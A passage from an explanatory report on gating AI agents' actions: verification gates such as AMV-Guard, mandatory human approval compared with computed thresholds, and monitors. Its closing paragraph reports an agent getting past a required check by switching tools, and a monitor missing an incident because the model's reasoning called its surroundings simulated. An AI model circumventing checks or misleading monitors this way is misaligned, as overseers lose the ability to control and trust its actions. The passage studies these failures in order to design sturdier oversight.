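A separate program can apply the threshold on the agent's behalf. Wang and colleagues, whose model of stored shipping addresses has regions for going ahead, checking and declining, built such a program, called AMV-Guard. When an agent proposes an action that would change something, AMV-Guard lists the stored facts the action relies on and estimates the chance that each is wrong from details such as its age and source. It runs a check only if the result could affect the decision enough to justify checking. It then allows or blocks the action.

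The researchers tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulation of everyday phone tasks, after secretly changing many of the facts the agent had stored. All four policies in the table allowed every safe action.

| Policy | Cases where a harmful action went ahead | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 67% | 0 | 68% |
| Check everything | 24% | 1.98 | 75% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 72% |
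| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 74% |

Checking everything still allowed some harm, probably because some facts had no check available and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard declined to act in such cases. It did not protect against bad plans, though, and 7 percent of runs ended in harm when the agent's own planning errors were counted.

This gate responds to the stakes, unlike the agents in AgentAbstain. When the researchers changed only the size of the possible loss, the gate ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16 percent of the medium ones and 63 percent of the high ones.

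It also has to look far enough ahead. A version that considered only one check at a time let through 17 percent of safe actions, because often no single check could justify going ahead. A version that considered two checks together let through 100 percent. Neither version let through any harmful actions. The short-run test in Gang and colleagues' retirement model fails for a similar reason.

Results were weaker in AppWorld, a different simulation, where the researchers used a simplified gate. With this gate, harmful actions went ahead in 7.9 percent of cases, compared with 19.0 percent without a gate, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5 to 28 percent. Checking everything reduced harm to 6.3 percent, but the agent completed only 11 percent of its tasks.

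### Fixed rules against computed thresholds

A designer can avoid relying on estimates by listing certain actions that always need a person's approval.

Suppose a step gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10 if it is not. Half the steps are sound (99.5 percent likely to be safe) and half are doubtful (80.5 percent). The agent can ask a person, who gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, and asking subtracts 0.1 from the step's value. If the agent can tell sound steps from doubtful ones, it should take the sound ones without asking and ask about the doubtful ones. The table shows the average value of a step when the agent mistakes some doubtful steps for sound ones. All figures in this example are new calculations.

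| Doubtful steps that the agent mistakes for sound ones | Computed threshold | Approval for every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| All | −0.10 | 0.71 |

The fixed rule of mandatory approval does worse by 0.05 per step than an agent with perfect judgement, but it does better once the agent misjudges more than 6 percent of the doubtful steps. In AgentAbstain, the models went ahead in about 22 percent of the runs where they should have held back. The comparison is loose because that benchmark concentrates on difficult cases, but for now it favors mandatory approval.

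The two approaches agree when an unsafe step would lose more than about 32, because an agent with accurate estimates would then ask about every step anyway. Putting very harmful actions on the list therefore adds no questions if the agent's estimates are accurate. The rule causes the most unnecessary questions for frequent steps that do little harm, where a computed threshold makes more sense.

Some fixed rules don't need a person to apply them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) ran an automatic check on 9,930 computer commands. It caught 95.8 percent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. Its simplest parts alone caught half of the errors with no false alarms.

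The simple parts can be more useful than the full check. Suppose 99 percent of an agent's commands are valid, a valid command again gains 1 and an invalid one loses 10, and the agent drops any command that the check flags. The simple parts raise the average value of a command from 0.89 to 0.94, while the full check leaves it at 0.89 because its false alarms cancel the benefit. Neither version can detect an unwise command unless it is also malformed.

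Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models has a stricter rule, which requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft wants the code to guide development from 2027. Microsoft has asked for comments, so the wording may change.

What this rule costs depends on what happens after the model fails. Consider an agent that is 99 percent confident that working around a restriction would be harmless, with the other numbers as before:

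| What the agent does | Average value if it is right 99% of the time | Average value if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Works around the restriction | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| Fails the task, and nobody follows up | 0 | 0 |
| Stops and asks someone who can lift the restriction | 0.84 | 0.71 |

If nobody follows up, the rule gives up a lot to avoid a small average loss, so it would be justified only if the possible harm were much larger. If the agent can hand the task back to someone, the rule loses 0.05 when the agent is well calibrated and gains 0.81 when it is overconfident.

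An agent that works around a restriction may also be ignoring evidence. Suppose restrictions cover half of all unsafe steps but only one in twenty safe steps. An agent that was 99 percent confident a step was safe before it met the restriction should afterward be only 90.8 percent confident, just below the static threshold of 90.9 percent. So a well-calibrated agent would often stop where the rule requires it to.

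A rule that an agent applies to itself can fail in the same way as a threshold. In AgentAbstain, Opus 4.7 got past a required check by using a different tool. Monitoring can also fail if it relies on the agent's account of its actions. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. Its newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The approval step for irreversible actions should therefore be outside the agent's control and not depend on how safe the agent believes the action to be.
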